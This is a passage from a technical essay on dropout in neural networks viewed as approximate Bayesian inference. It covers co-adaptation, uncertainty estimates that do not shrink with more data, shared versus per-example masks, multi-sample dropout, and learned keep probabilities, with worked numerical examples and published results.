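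The bound can be low even when all submodels fit equally well, because they may all fit poorly. At w = (0, 0), every submodel in the example has log-likelihood −2, so the gap is zero but the bound is −2, compared with −1 at w = (1, 0). Training balances how well the submodels fit against how equally they fit.

This gives a more precise meaning to an old explanation of dropout. Hinton and colleagues wanted to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only alongside particular other units. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2018) lists several accounts of why dropout works, including the argument by Srivastava and colleagues that it breaks up "conspiracies" between hidden units. We can build a small example from the same four observations. Let the features now be a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₂. The output is still x₁, which is a − b, so the weights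 (1, −1) fit perfectly when both features are on, and b serves only to cancel the x₂ in a. With only a on, the squared error is 4, the same as predicting zero. With only b on, it rises to 8.

With ten copies of the data, the two objectives rank the co-adapted weights very differently against the weights that dropout learns:

| Weights on a and b | Dropout bound | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
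| (1, −1) | −20 | −1.39 |
| (0.57, −0.29) | −14.29 | −6.68 |

The marginal likelihood does not penalize co-adaptation between features a and b. The mask that keeps both features explains all the data, and ten copies of the data are enough to give that mask nearly all the posterior probability. Dropout training moves away from co-adaptation because half of its random masks keep one feature and drop the other. It favors weights that make a useful alone and let b do little harm when a is missing.

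In this example, the protection against co-adaptation comes entirely from q staying at the prior. An exact Bayesian average over shared masks would not provide it. This is a problem for explaining dropout's success by its closeness to Bayesian model averaging, because here a closer approximation would reduce the benefit.

Dropout's weights solve the usual least-squares equations with every off-diagonal entry of XᵀX multiplied by p and the diagonal unchanged. *Deep Insights*, a chapter on dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, derives the same solution with an added prior on the weights. It notes that scaling down the off-diagonal entries makes linear regression less sensitive to features that nearly duplicate one another. *Ridge Regularization* compares the effect to random forests, which consider only a random subset of the variables at each split, so that variables come to substitute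 for each other.

It is less clear whether this carries over to other models. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* finds nearly the opposite for one kind of feature in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In that model, the dropout penalty favours rare features that are positively co-adapted with others, where the combination allows a confident prediction whenever the rare feature is present. So "dropout prevents co-adaptation" fairly summarises the squared-error case but is too simple as a general law.

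### Averaging models and combining them

A method that ignores the posterior must predict worse than one that follows it if one of the submodels is true, but not necessarily otherwise. Thomas Minka set out this condition in a two-page note, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), a decade before dropout. He was answering a paper by Domingos, who had compared Bayesian model averaging with other ways of pooling models, found that it did worst, and suspected a flaw in it. Minka replied that the only flaw was the belief that Bayesian model averaging is a method for combining models.

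Bayesian model averaging, he wrote, is "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads its weight over several only while there is too little data to identify that hypothesis. As more data arrive, the weight moves to the most probable hypothesis and stays there, as the table of copies shows for mask 10. Model combination instead assumes that a mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than any of them alone.

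Minka's example has points in a plane and three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and each hypothesis is one circle. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging instead shifts its weight to the topmost circle, which fits slightly better than the others, and its test accuracy falls as the training set grows. He remarks that even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight will eventually go to the second hypothesis. If both hypotheses assume a 20% rate of mislabelling, each extra mistake divides a hypothesis's odds by four, and the worse one makes one extra mistake per 10,000 points on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about 33,000 points.

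Minka suggests that a Bayesian can still combine models by treating each weighted combination of the hypotheses as its own hypothesis and averaging over those. In the circles example, this converges to the uniform vote. The idea is related to stacking, which chooses the weights so that the combined prediction is good. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, treats Bayesian model averaging and Bayesian stacking as distinct methods, each with its own theory.

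Dropout's equal weighting looks more like model combination than Bayesian model averaging. If no single submodel of a network is true, as is surely normal, then concentrating the weight on one of the very many masks could well hurt, and weighting them all equally could be better. This is probably the best defence of equal weighting for prediction.

But dropout training does not fit the combination either. With the original features and weights (2, 0), half the submodels predict 2 at x₁ = 1 and half predict 0, so their equally weighted average is 1, which is exactly right. The errors cancel, as they do among Minka's circles. Yet the dropout bound at these weights is −2, the same as for a network that always predicts zero. In the identity above, the error of the average has dropped to 0, but the penalty, which measures how far the submodels disagree, has risen to 4. Dropout minimises the average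 error of the submodels, so it fits each one to predict well alone, and errors that cancel in the average do not improve the objective. Training ends at (1, 0), where the average prediction is half the correct value.

Standard dropout therefore fits neither of Minka's two categories well. Its training objective comes from a model in which a single mask generated all the data, but the procedure weights all submodels equally and never tests whether equal weights are a good choice.

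### Uncertainty that does not shrink

There is no comparable defence for using dropout to estimate uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, presented dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model, and concluded that a network trained with dropout can estimate its own uncertainty. In practice, one runs MC dropout and uses the spread of the outputs to measure the model's uncertainty. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that this spread does not shrink as data accumulate.

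The four-observation example shows that standard dropout does not weight submodels by their posterior probability. At x₁ = 1 and the weights (1, 0), the submodels drawn by MC dropout output 1 or 0 with equal probability, so their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 whether the data are the original four observations, two copies of them or ten. Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation falls from 0.32 with the original data to 0.13 with two copies and 0.00005 with ten.

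Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, restate Osband's derivation and correct the way it computed the optimal weights. Their network has no inputs. It adds up K weights, each with its own switch, and learns to predict a set of measurements with average ȳ. If all the weights converge to the same value, as they expect under dropout, that value is

w = ȳ / (Kp − p + 1)

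which is the formula for identical copies of a feature again, with K in place of k. The variance of the output over random masks is then

Kp(1−p)ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)²

In this expression, the variance depends on the keep probability, the size of the network, and ȳ itself, but not on the number of measurements or their noise. Doubling the quantity to be predicted therefore doubles the standard deviation that dropout gives.

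They checked this with K = 500 and two sets of 3,200 measurements around a mean of 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the formula gives a variance of 0.199 for both sets, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. At a rate of 0.2, it gives 0.050, and they measured 0.058 and 0.076. They attribute the excess to sampling noise. Unequal weights seem a likelier cause, because any spread among the weights adds variance and a million forward passes leave little sampling noise. The results did support the formula's main prediction, that a tenfold difference in measurement noise makes little difference to dropout's spread.

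With a flat prior, the textbook posterior variance for the mean of 3,200 measurements is the noise variance divided by 3,200, which is 0.0003 for the quiet data and 0.03 for the noisy data. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 overstates this variance by a factor of roughly 640 for the quiet data and about 6 for the noisy data. With 32 million measurements, both textbook variances would be ten thousand times smaller, but dropout's would still be 0.199.

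Non-linear networks behaved similarly in Verdoja and Kyrki's other tests, with one exception. When they trained a small network on noisy data with a mean of 0.5 everywhere and allowed the last layer an offset, training set all the weights to zero and the offset to 0.5. Dropping units then had no effect on the output, so the estimated uncertainty was zero. Without the offset, the estimated uncertainty was constant and proportional to the dropout rate. They conclude that the spread is uncalibrated on its own, and that users have to adjust the dropout rate until the spread matches the uncertainty they need to represent.

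In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the objection into a general lemma. For any network architecture, any loss and any fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset does not change the distribution of outputs that dropout produces after training. This is because training minimises an average over the examples, and duplication leaves that average unchanged. They admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived". Their concern was reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and often picks each action with the probability that it is the best. If those probabilities come from dropout, they are the same whether the program has seen its evidence once or a thousand times, so they give no sound basis for deciding when it has explored enough.

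### Replies to Osband

The most direct reply is that the objection holds for a fixed dropout rate but not for a tuned one. *Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that if one optimises the keep probability p along with the weights, p goes to 1 as the data grow, and the approximate posterior collapses to a point, as a posterior should. In the example, the average squared error per observation at the best weights is 1 − p. Only the entropy term in the objective favours randomness, and its size does not depend on the number of observations, so with enough data the error term outweighs it and drives p towards 1.

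Gal, Hron and Kendall built a method on this in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). They explain that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it cannot do very far without ruining the fit. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4. The rates moved in the right direction, but they are still high for a straight line and 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues answered in a footnote that the approximation improves in the limit but has no guarantees on how fast it converges or how far it is from exact inference.

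Another reply is that the mask distribution was never meant to be a posterior. Melis and colleagues repeat Osband's point and trace it to the fixed rate in q, but they warn that a more flexible q could ruin the regularisation for which people use dropout. In their view the fixed q acts as part of the model, so they start from a model that includes the random masks by definition and build their family of models on it. *Deep Insights* found that choosing the dropout rate by the bound worked in some experiments and failed in others. To explain this, it similarly suggests that the rate may be a property of the model rather than of the approximation, so that changing the rate changes the evidence being bounded.

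Nalisnick and colleagues state this view most clearly. If each weight has a normal prior, multiplying it by a random switch is exactly equivalent to giving it a spike-and-slab prior, under which the weight is zero with some probability and otherwise drawn from a broad distribution. This holds for any architecture. The distribution of the switches is then a prior, which should not change when data arrive, so a constant dropout rate is expected.

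This answers the objection that dropout is a defective posterior by giving up the claim that it is a posterior. The spread of outputs under random masks then comes from the prior over the switches, with the weights fixed at their trained values, so there is no longer a justification for reading it as uncertainty that more data could reduce. Folgoc and co-authors have since questioned whether MC dropout is Bayesian at all. The model still has a posterior over the switches, but it has to be computed separately. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that Kuo and Mallick had already multiplied weights by switches in linear regression in 1998, and call their work a precursor to dropout. But Kuo and Mallick wanted the inclusion probabilities, such as the 0.881 and 0.378 in the example, which standard dropout doesn't calculate.

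## Does one mask hold for the whole dataset, or is a new one drawn for each example?

The dropout bound applies to two different models, and dropout training is the same for both. In Maeda's model, which the last two sections used, one unknown mask holds for the whole dataset. In the other, each example has its own mask, following the training loop, which draws a new mask at every step. The two models make different predictions and respond differently to more data.

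### Two likelihoods with the same bound

Write E_z for the average over masks drawn from the prior. With a shared mask, the log marginal likelihood is

log E_z Π_t p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)

With fresh masks it is

Σ_t log E_z p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)

The formulas differ only in whether we average over masks after multiplying the examples' likelihoods together or separately for each example. Under the shared-mask model, a single unknown submodel produced all the outputs. This is model selection under uncertainty, the situation Minka described. The fresh-mask model is a mixture, in which each output comes from its own randomly chosen submodel. Statisticians call the mask in this model a hidden variable because it has a separate unobserved value for every example, whereas a parameter has one value for the whole dataset.

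Jensen's inequality gives both bounds. For the logarithm, it states that the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. Applied once to the whole product, it gives

log E_z Π_t p(y_t|x_t, z, θ) ≥ E_z log Π_t p(y_t|x_t, z, θ) = Σ_t E_z log p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)

Applied to each example separately, it gives

Σ_t log E_z p(y_t|x_t, z, θ) ≥ Σ_t E_z log p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)

Both right-hand sides equal the dropout bound. This bound depends only on the distribution of each example's own mask, not on how the masks of different examples are related, so the argument also works for any scheme in between, such as one mask per group of examples.

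In the four observations from the previous section, y = x₁ and the noise variance is 1. The log-likelihoods here omit the constant that is the same for every mask. With weights (1, 0) and p = 0.5, a mask that keeps x₁ fits every observation exactly, and a mask that drops it has a log-likelihood of −0.5 on each. The shared-mask value is log(½ + ½e⁻²), and the fresh-mask value is 4 log(½ + ½e^(−0.5)).

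If two observations each have a single feature x = 1 with weight 1, but their outputs are 1 and 0, the first fits exactly with the feature on and the second with it off.

| Data | Shared mask | Fresh masks | Dropout bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations, y = x₁ | −0.566 | −0.876 | −1 |
| Two conflicting observations | −0.5 | −0.438 | −0.5 |

The second row reverses the order of the two likelihoods, so neither model always fits better. Scoring the observations one at a time shows why. Both models give the first of the four a log-probability of −0.219. The fresh-mask model gives the other three the same score, because evidence about one mask has no bearing on the next. Under a shared mask, each observation makes it more probable that x₁ is on, and the next three score −0.161, −0.112 and −0.074. With the conflicting pair, the first observation raises the probability of the wrong mask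 for the second, which then scores −0.281 under the shared mask instead of −0.219.

### Which likelihood do the trained weights suit?

The two models have the same bound, so they also have the same gradient, weight updates and final weights. We therefore can't tell from the training objective which model the user has in mind, but we can still ask which model's likelihood the final weights come closer to maximising.

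The previous section used a pair of co-adapted features, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₂, where the weights (1, −1) fit perfectly but only if both features are on. Here are the same numbers for ten copies of the data, with the fresh-mask likelihood added:

| Weights on a and b | Dropout bound | Shared mask | Fresh masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −20 | −1.39 | −15.03 |
| (0.57, −0.29) | −14.29 | −6.68 | −13.00 |

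The weights that dropout learns have a higher likelihood when a new mask is drawn for each example, but not when one mask is shared across the dataset. Exact averaging over fresh masks would therefore discourage co-adaptation, because the model must predict every example with a random set of features on, and no amount of data rules out the unhelpful masks.

The regression with a duplicated feature and 30 examples shows the same pattern. The bound peaks when both weights are 0.32, the fresh-mask likelihood when they are 0.33, and the shared-mask likelihood when they are 0.49. These are small linear examples, but in both the fresh-mask model better describes how dropout training affects the weights.

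### Predictions for a new input

Under fresh masks, a new input x* comes with a new mask, and the training data hold no information about it. The exact prediction, for given weights, is therefore

p(y*|x*, θ) = E_z p(y*|x*, z, θ)

which is an average over the prior. MC dropout estimates exactly this. Dropout's prediction of 0.5 at x₁ = 1 in the four-observation example, a poor approximation under Maeda's model, is therefore exact under fresh masks.

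This also affects Osband's objection that dropout's spread doesn't shrink with more data. If every example has its own mask, the spread is variation between examples, which more data cannot remove. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) accept this in *Contextual Dropout*, which gives each input its own distribution of masks. They write that their method relies only on aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes rather than ignorance about the model.

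The reply works only if the variation is real, but in the example the output at x₁ = 1 is always 1. With ten copies of the data, the log marginal likelihood is −0.69 for a shared mask and −8.76 for fresh masks, a Bayes factor of about 3,200 in favour of the shared mask. Comparing these two likelihoods would distinguish the models, but dropout training computes neither.

Interpreting dropout as drawing a new mask for each example also gives up most of what Maeda wanted from the Bayesian interpretation. The model is then a mixture of submodels with proportions fixed in advance, so no submodel gains or loses weight as the dataset grows. There is therefore no posterior over submodels to average with and no selection of features.

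### Who assumes which model

Maeda clearly distinguishes the two models and criticizes earlier work for treating the mask as a hidden variable, inferred "sample by sample", when it could be a parameter inferred from all the data.

Wang and Manning made training about ten times faster by approximating a unit's total input with a normal distribution. This depends on averaging over masks separately for each example, because the total for one example is a single number that a mean and a variance can describe. If all the examples shared a mask, their totals would depend on the same random choices, and the method would need their joint distribution. Summaries can easily lose this distinction. For example, *ICML Highlight*, by the Princeton group LIPS, describes the result as a lower bound on the "model evidence" of logistic regression, a term that usually refers to parameters shared by the whole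 dataset.

The other target is Ba and Frey's *Adaptive dropout for training deep neural networks* (2013). Their method, standout, uses a second network to compute the probability of keeping each unit from the activity of the units below it, so each input has its own distribution of masks. Maeda counts this as a hidden-variable model, but Ba and Frey reject that description. They call their distribution "an approximation to a Bayesian posterior distribution over model architectures", and admit that a posterior that depends on the test input may at first seem inappropriate. They argue that an exact posterior over networks would contain strong correlations between layers, and that standout captures some of them.

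Maeda's label seems better. One posterior for all inputs can include correlations between layers, but a posterior over a single mask for the whole dataset cannot change when a new input arrives. Ba and Frey's description of the method also fits drawing a new mask for each example. They compare the submodels to experts that each perform well on part of the input space, and the second network determines which to switch on.

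The gains from choosing masks by input depended on how the network was trained. When the networks first learned to reproduce their inputs, standout reached an error rate of 0.80% on MNIST, against 0.89% for dropout. On NORB, a set of images of objects in five categories, it reached 5.8% against 7.0%. Without that first stage, the error rates were 1.17% for standout and 1.14% for dropout on MNIST, and 13.86% and 14.14% on NORB. Ba and Frey reported these last results in their reply to reviewers, which the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, and called them indistinguishable.

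Fan and colleagues say that ordinary dropout draws a new mask for each example, but they write its marginal likelihood with a single mask for the whole dataset. Melis and colleagues use a shared mask in one derivation and per-example masks in another. Both forms give the same bound, so switching between them does not make either paper's bound wrong.

### Several masks for each example

Noh, You and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise*, assume fresh masks and try to get closer to their likelihood. Instead of one mask per example, they draw S masks z₁, …, z_S and maximise the average of

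log (1/S) Σ_s p(y_t|x_t, z_s, θ)

With S = 1 this is ordinary dropout. As S grows, the value never decreases, and it approaches log E_z p(y_t|x_t, z, θ), the example's term in the fresh-mask likelihood. For the four observations, the value is −1 with one mask, −0.938 with two and −0.891 with eight, and its limit is −0.876.

The training step changes in one respect. The program runs the network forward and backward once for each mask, and then averages the S gradients with the weights

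w_s = p(y_t|x_t, z_s, θ) / Σ_r p(y_t|x_t, z_r, θ)

where r also runs over the S masks. Suppose one of two masks keeps x₁ and the other drops it. Their likelihoods are 1 and 0.607, so the gradients get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The masks that predict an example better count for more in the update for that example. In effect, the weights estimate each mask's posterior probability given this one example. They don't accumulate from one example to the next, so a mask that has done well on a thousand earlier examples has no advantage on the next.

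For this reason the method tightens only the fresh-mask bound. In the four-observation example, as the number of masks grows, the objective approaches −0.876, not the shared-mask value of −0.566. For the two conflicting observations, two masks already give −0.469, which is above the shared-mask value of −0.5, so the objective is not a lower bound on the shared-mask likelihood. Approaching that likelihood would require running each of the S masks over the whole dataset and averaging the resulting products of per-example likelihoods, and this average no longer splits into one term per example.

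Even with fresh masks, convergence to the limit can be slow. According to *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), estimates weighted in this way are known to scale badly when the hidden variable has many dimensions, and a dropout mask has one dimension for each feature or hidden unit it can drop. Nalisnick and colleagues considered a variant that weights masks by their rank instead of their exact likelihoods, which limits how far a single high-likelihood mask can dominate.

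Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, reached almost the same objective, although they started with one set of unknown weights for the whole dataset. They used a family of objectives with an adjustable number α. As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the usual variational one. At α = 1, the data term averages the likelihood separately for each example before taking the log, and the objective also includes a penalty on large weights.

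### Do more masks help because the bound is tighter?

In 2017, Noh and colleagues tested their method on a wide residual network, a 28-layer image classifier with shortcut connections around its layers, at a dropout rate of 0.5. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small colour images in 10 and 100 classes. The figures are test errors in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
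|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 3.88 | 19.12 |
| Ordinary dropout, four times as long | 4.48 | 20.70 |
| Four masks per example | 3.58 | 18.01 |
| Eight masks per example | 3.55 | 17.63 |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 is large compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.24 points for ordinary dropout). On CIFAR-10 the gain is a third of a point, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy rose from 60.19% to 60.41% with eight masks in answering questions about images, and from 92.49% to 92.73% with five masks in recognising actions in videos, where ten or fifteen masks gave no further gain.

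The longer run rules out the explanation that the extra masks merely provide more training. It doesn't show that the tighter bound is responsible, because drawing several masks per example also makes each gradient less noisy. *Multi-Sample Dropout for Accelerated Training and Better Generalization* (Inoue, 2019) also draws several masks per example, but averages their losses, which means averaging the log-likelihoods with equal weights. The expected value of that average is the same for any number of masks, so the objective remains the ordinary dropout bound.

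Inoue nevertheless found improvements with eight masks in the last layers of an eight-layer network. The error fell from 7.95% to 7.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.9% to 29.8% on CIFAR-100, but on the much larger ImageNet the drop from 27.5% to 27.4% was within the noise. He credited the accuracy to the tighter bound of Noh and colleagues, but his objective does not have a tighter bound. A better explanation comes from his own experiments, in which repeating each example within a training batch, with a different mask each time, gave nearly the same results but took more computation. The share of Noh and colleagues' gain that comes from the weighting remains unclear, because the networks in the two papers differ too much for a direct comparison. Training the same network with each kind of average would settle the question.

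### One mask per batch or per sequence

Training programs process examples in batches, and can use one mask for a whole batch. Graham, Reizenstein and Robinson (2015) did this in *Efficient batchwise dropout training using submatrices* to save time, because the computer can then skip the dropped units. They trained twelve networks with each method on MNIST, in batches of 100, and the average error was 1.04% with one mask per batch and 1.03% with one per example. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the errors were 7.70% and 7.63%, respectively.

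One mask per batch still gives hundreds of thousands of masks over a training run, and the expected gradient is unchanged, so this result is not evidence for sharing one mask across the whole dataset. Graham and colleagues also restricted the number of masks that training cycled through. With a single mask for the whole run, half of the hidden units were never trained, and the full network did worse at test time than a network half its size trained without dropout. The error fell as they allowed more masks, with diminishing returns once there were hundreds. Fixing one mask during training fits a single submodel and doesn't average over the unknown mask.

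In a recurrent network, the same question arises within a single example. The network reads a text one word at a time, using the same units at every step, so the program can keep one mask for the whole sequence or draw a new one at each step. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 for keeping the mask fixed across time steps, a method that became known as variational dropout. In their tests on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it had an advantage of about 15 points in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

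Melis and colleagues found a much smaller difference after careful tuning in 2018. These are their test perplexities:

| Network | One mask for all time steps | New mask at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million weights | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| 24 million weights | 56.0 | 56.9 |

Fixed masks were slightly better in both cases. Melis and colleagues showed that the derivation of the bound also holds when new masks are drawn at each step, so there is no theoretical reason to call either version more Bayesian.

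Masks can also be shared across the width or depth of a network. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (2026) compares these schemes with independent masks, examining how the difference between dropout and a related method that masks gradients shrinks as networks grow. The difference shrinks with both width and depth when masks are independent, only with depth when they are shared across width, and only with width when they are shared across depth.

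### When the keep probabilities are learned

The two models have different objectives when the trial distribution q differs from the prior p(z). As Fan and colleagues explain, the penalty KL(q‖p(z)) applies once for the whole dataset if the mask is shared, and once per example if each example gets a new mask. Standard dropout sets q equal to the prior, so both penalties are zero and the difference does not arise.

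In the four-observation example, let q keep x₁ with probability λ. The average log-likelihood is −2(1 − λ) for both models. The objective subtracts one KL term with a shared mask, which makes the best λ 0.881, and four with fresh masks, which makes it 0.622. With ten copies of the data, the shared-mask optimum rises to 1 to eight decimal places, while the fresh-mask optimum stays at 0.622. Anyone learning the keep probabilities from the data therefore has to choose between the two models first.

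## Can the weights on the submodels be learned from the data?

The weights can be learned, but only approximately. Standard dropout keeps the trial distribution q at the prior over masks, regardless of the data. Maeda's second algorithm adjusts q during training so that it samples better-fitting masks more often. To keep the computation manageable, it treats the switches in a mask as independent, each with its own probability, which works poorly when features overlap.

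### Updating the keep probabilities

Maeda gives q an adjustable parameter λ, the probability that a switch is on (Maeda calls this the dropout rate). All features can share one λ, or each can have its own λ_i. The best λ maximises the bound F and so brings q as close as possible to the posterior over masks.

The dropout loop gains one step. After drawing a mask z_t from q(z|λ) and updating the weights as usual, the program moves λ a small distance in the direction

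log p(y_t|x_t, z_t, θ) · ∂ log q(z_t|λ)/∂λ + δ · ∂/∂λ ( E_q[log p(z)] − E_q[log q(z|λ)] )

The first term measures the fit to the data. λ controls how likely each mask is to be drawn, so we can't get the gradient just by differentiating the log-likelihood under the drawn mask. But the derivative of q equals q times the derivative of log q, so the derivative of an average over q is also an average over q, which we can estimate without bias from one random draw. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE.

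The bracket in the second term contains the prior and the entropy of q, and equals −KL(q‖p(z)). When the switches are independent, its derivative can be computed without sampling. For feature i, the derivative is log(p/(1−p)) − log(λ_i/(1−λ_i)), which pulls λ_i toward the prior keep probability p. The factor δ should be 1/T, because the penalty applies once to the whole dataset while each step uses a single example.

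Setting the average update to zero shows where the rates settle:

log(λ_i/(1−λ_i)) = log(p/(1−p)) + T · Δ_i

Here Δ_i is the average gain in log-likelihood per example from having feature i on, with the other switches drawn from q, and T · Δ_i is the evidence for the feature. In the four-observation example with weights (1, 0), the evidence for x₁ is 2, which gives the earlier inclusion probability of 0.881. If all features share one λ, the average evidence over all features replaces T · Δ_i.

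The score-function estimator is correct on average but very noisy. In the same example at λ = 0.5, one observation has a log-likelihood of −0.92 with x₁ on and −1.42 with it off, including the constant from the normal distribution. The first term of the update is then −1.84 or +2.84 with equal probability, although the true derivative is 0.5. Most of that noise comes from the constant, which doesn't affect the true derivative. With hundreds of switches, the effects of the others add more noise to each switch's update.

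### Maeda's experiment

Maeda tested the algorithm on a simulated classification problem with 1,000 features. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first 100 features are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −0.1 or +0.1, depending on the label. The other 900 are pure noise. Maeda used 2,000 training, 1,000 validation and 20,000 test examples, and the model was logistic regression with a switch on every feature.

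The best possible accuracy is about 84.1%. The log-odds of label 1 are 0.2 times the sum of the informative features, so the best rule predicts 1 when that sum is positive. Given label 1, the sum has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, so it is positive with probability Φ(1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Maeda compared maximum likelihood, standard dropout at a rate of 0.5, dropout with one learned rate for all features, and dropout with a learned rate for each feature. The single learned rate went to zero, and its accuracy was almost the same as maximum likelihood's. Standard dropout did slightly better than both. With separate rates, only the informative features ended with low dropout rates, and the accuracy came close to the theoretical limit.

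The success of separate rates is what the bound predicts. Maeda does not state the prior, so suppose it is one half. At the ideal weight of 0.2, an informative feature raises the average log-likelihood by about 0.00225 per example when the other informative features are on. Over 2,000 examples that is evidence of 4.5, and a keep probability of 0.99. A noise feature with weight zero has no evidence either way and stays at 0.5. (Maeda set δ to 1/1,000, although there were 2,000 training examples. This doubles the penalty and lowers the 0.99 to 0.90, which leaves the pattern intact.)

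The common rate is harder to explain. At the ideal weights, the evidence averaged over all 1,000 features is about 0.6, which gives a keep probability of 0.64, well below the 1 that would mean no dropout. Overfitting probably explains the difference. Raising the common keep probability to suit the 100 informative features also reduces the noise on the 900 useless ones. Their weights can then fit chance patterns, and that fit counts as evidence for keeping those features.

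Without dropout, this model can probably fit the training set perfectly. Thomas Cover showed that 2,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels, have a one-half probability of being separable by a plane through the origin, and the real signal makes separation almost certain here. The log-likelihood can then approach zero, leaving only the penalty of 1,000 · log 2, so F is about −693. With the ideal weights and the best common rate, F is only about −940. The bound is therefore higher for the overfitted model, because it includes a penalty for the masks but none for the fitted weights.

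This is inconclusive, because Maeda's doubled penalty would reverse the order, giving about −1,390 for the overfitted model and −960 for the ideal weights. Either the prior favoured keeping features, or the noisy updates drove the common rate to zero.

Maeda shows the accuracies only in a graph, and the experiment has no hidden units, although the theory covers them. The version with separate rates has a prior and four step-size constants, and Maeda chose the constants from 144 combinations using the validation data, yet writes that this version has no hyperparameter to tune.

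### Useless features fall back to the prior

Three years before Maeda, Kappen and Gómez (2011), in *The Variational Garrote*, had worked out nearly the same scheme for linear regression, with one mask for the whole dataset, independent switches, and a single fitted value for each weight. In linear regression the average over masks has an exact formula, so they needed no random draws. At the optimum,

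log(λ_i/(1−λ_i)) = log(p/(1−p)) + w_i² Σ_t x_ti² / (2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. The last term is the evidence for feature i. It can never be negative, so the data never push a feature below its prior probability, as in the earlier regression with fitted weights, and the prior has to do the work of removing features.

Kappen and Gómez therefore used a low prior, which they chose by cross-validation. One of their tests had 50 training examples and 100 features, only one of them relevant. In one run, the best prior log-odds were about −21. With a weight of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the relevant feature has evidence of about 50/2 = 25. Adding this to the prior log-odds gives about 4, which is a keep probability of about 0.98. A useless feature typically has evidence of about 0.5 and stays off. Over 20 runs, the Variational Garrote kept 1.2 features on average, while lasso, a regression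 that penalises the absolute size of the weights, kept 8.65. The test errors were 1.01 for the Variational Garrote, 1.17 for lasso and 1.80 for ridge regression, compared with 0.98 for the true weights.

Even with one feature, the method's bound can have two local optima when the feature correlates strongly with the output and the prior is very low. The feature is almost surely off at one optimum and almost surely on at the other, and which one the program finds depends on where it starts. Kappen and Gómez therefore ran the calculation twice, once raising the prior in small steps and once lowering it, and kept the solution with the better bound.

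Recent work has revived the method with modern gradient-based training. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Garrote for Statistical Physics-based Sparse and Robust Variable Selection*, simulated data with 256 features and 256 examples. The Variational Garrote predicted best with 5 relevant features, lasso with 80, and ridge regression with 192, where the Variational Garrote did poorly. Learning which features to drop therefore helped mainly when most of them were useless, as in Maeda's experiment. Lee, Soh and Jo (2026), in *Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems*, compared the Variational Garrote with lasso at reconstructing sounds and medical scans from incomplete measurements, and found that it often had the lower error when measurements were scarcest. They chose each method's regularisation strength to minimise the same error they report, so the results show the best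 case for both.

### Two identical features

Independent switches cannot represent "one of these two, but not both". For example, suppose two features are identical copies with values ±1, each with weight 1, and y equals the feature. The noise variance is 1, and each switch has a prior probability of one half of being on. With exactly one copy on, the prediction is perfect. With neither on, the prediction is 0, and with both on, it is twice the right value. Either way the error is 1 in size, so the log-likelihood per observation is 0.5 lower than with one copy on.

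The posterior therefore puts most of its probability on exactly one copy being on, with each copy equally likely to be the one. The probability of this outcome is 0.88 after four observations and 0.99 after ten, but each copy's inclusion probability is still exactly 0.5.

An independent q can approximate this posterior in two ways. It can keep each copy with probability one half, but then half its draws are the two bad masks. Or it can always keep one copy and never the other, but then it misses one of the two good masks. The table gives KL(q‖p(z|D, θ)) for each.

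| Observations | Both copies at 0.5 | One copy always on, the other off | Best independent keep probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.434 | 0.820 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.814 | 0.700 | 0.99 and 0.01 |

With up to four observations, the best keep probabilities are both one half. With more than four, the best values move apart. With ten, Maeda's algorithm would ideally end with one copy nearly always on and the other nearly always off, and which copy stays on depends on the starting point and the random draws.

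The predictions don't suffer, since one copy with weight 1 predicts exactly what the posterior average predicts. But the learned rates are misleading as a measure of importance. They make a feature look irrelevant even though it is just as informative as its duplicate, and its irrelevance looks more certain as the data grow.

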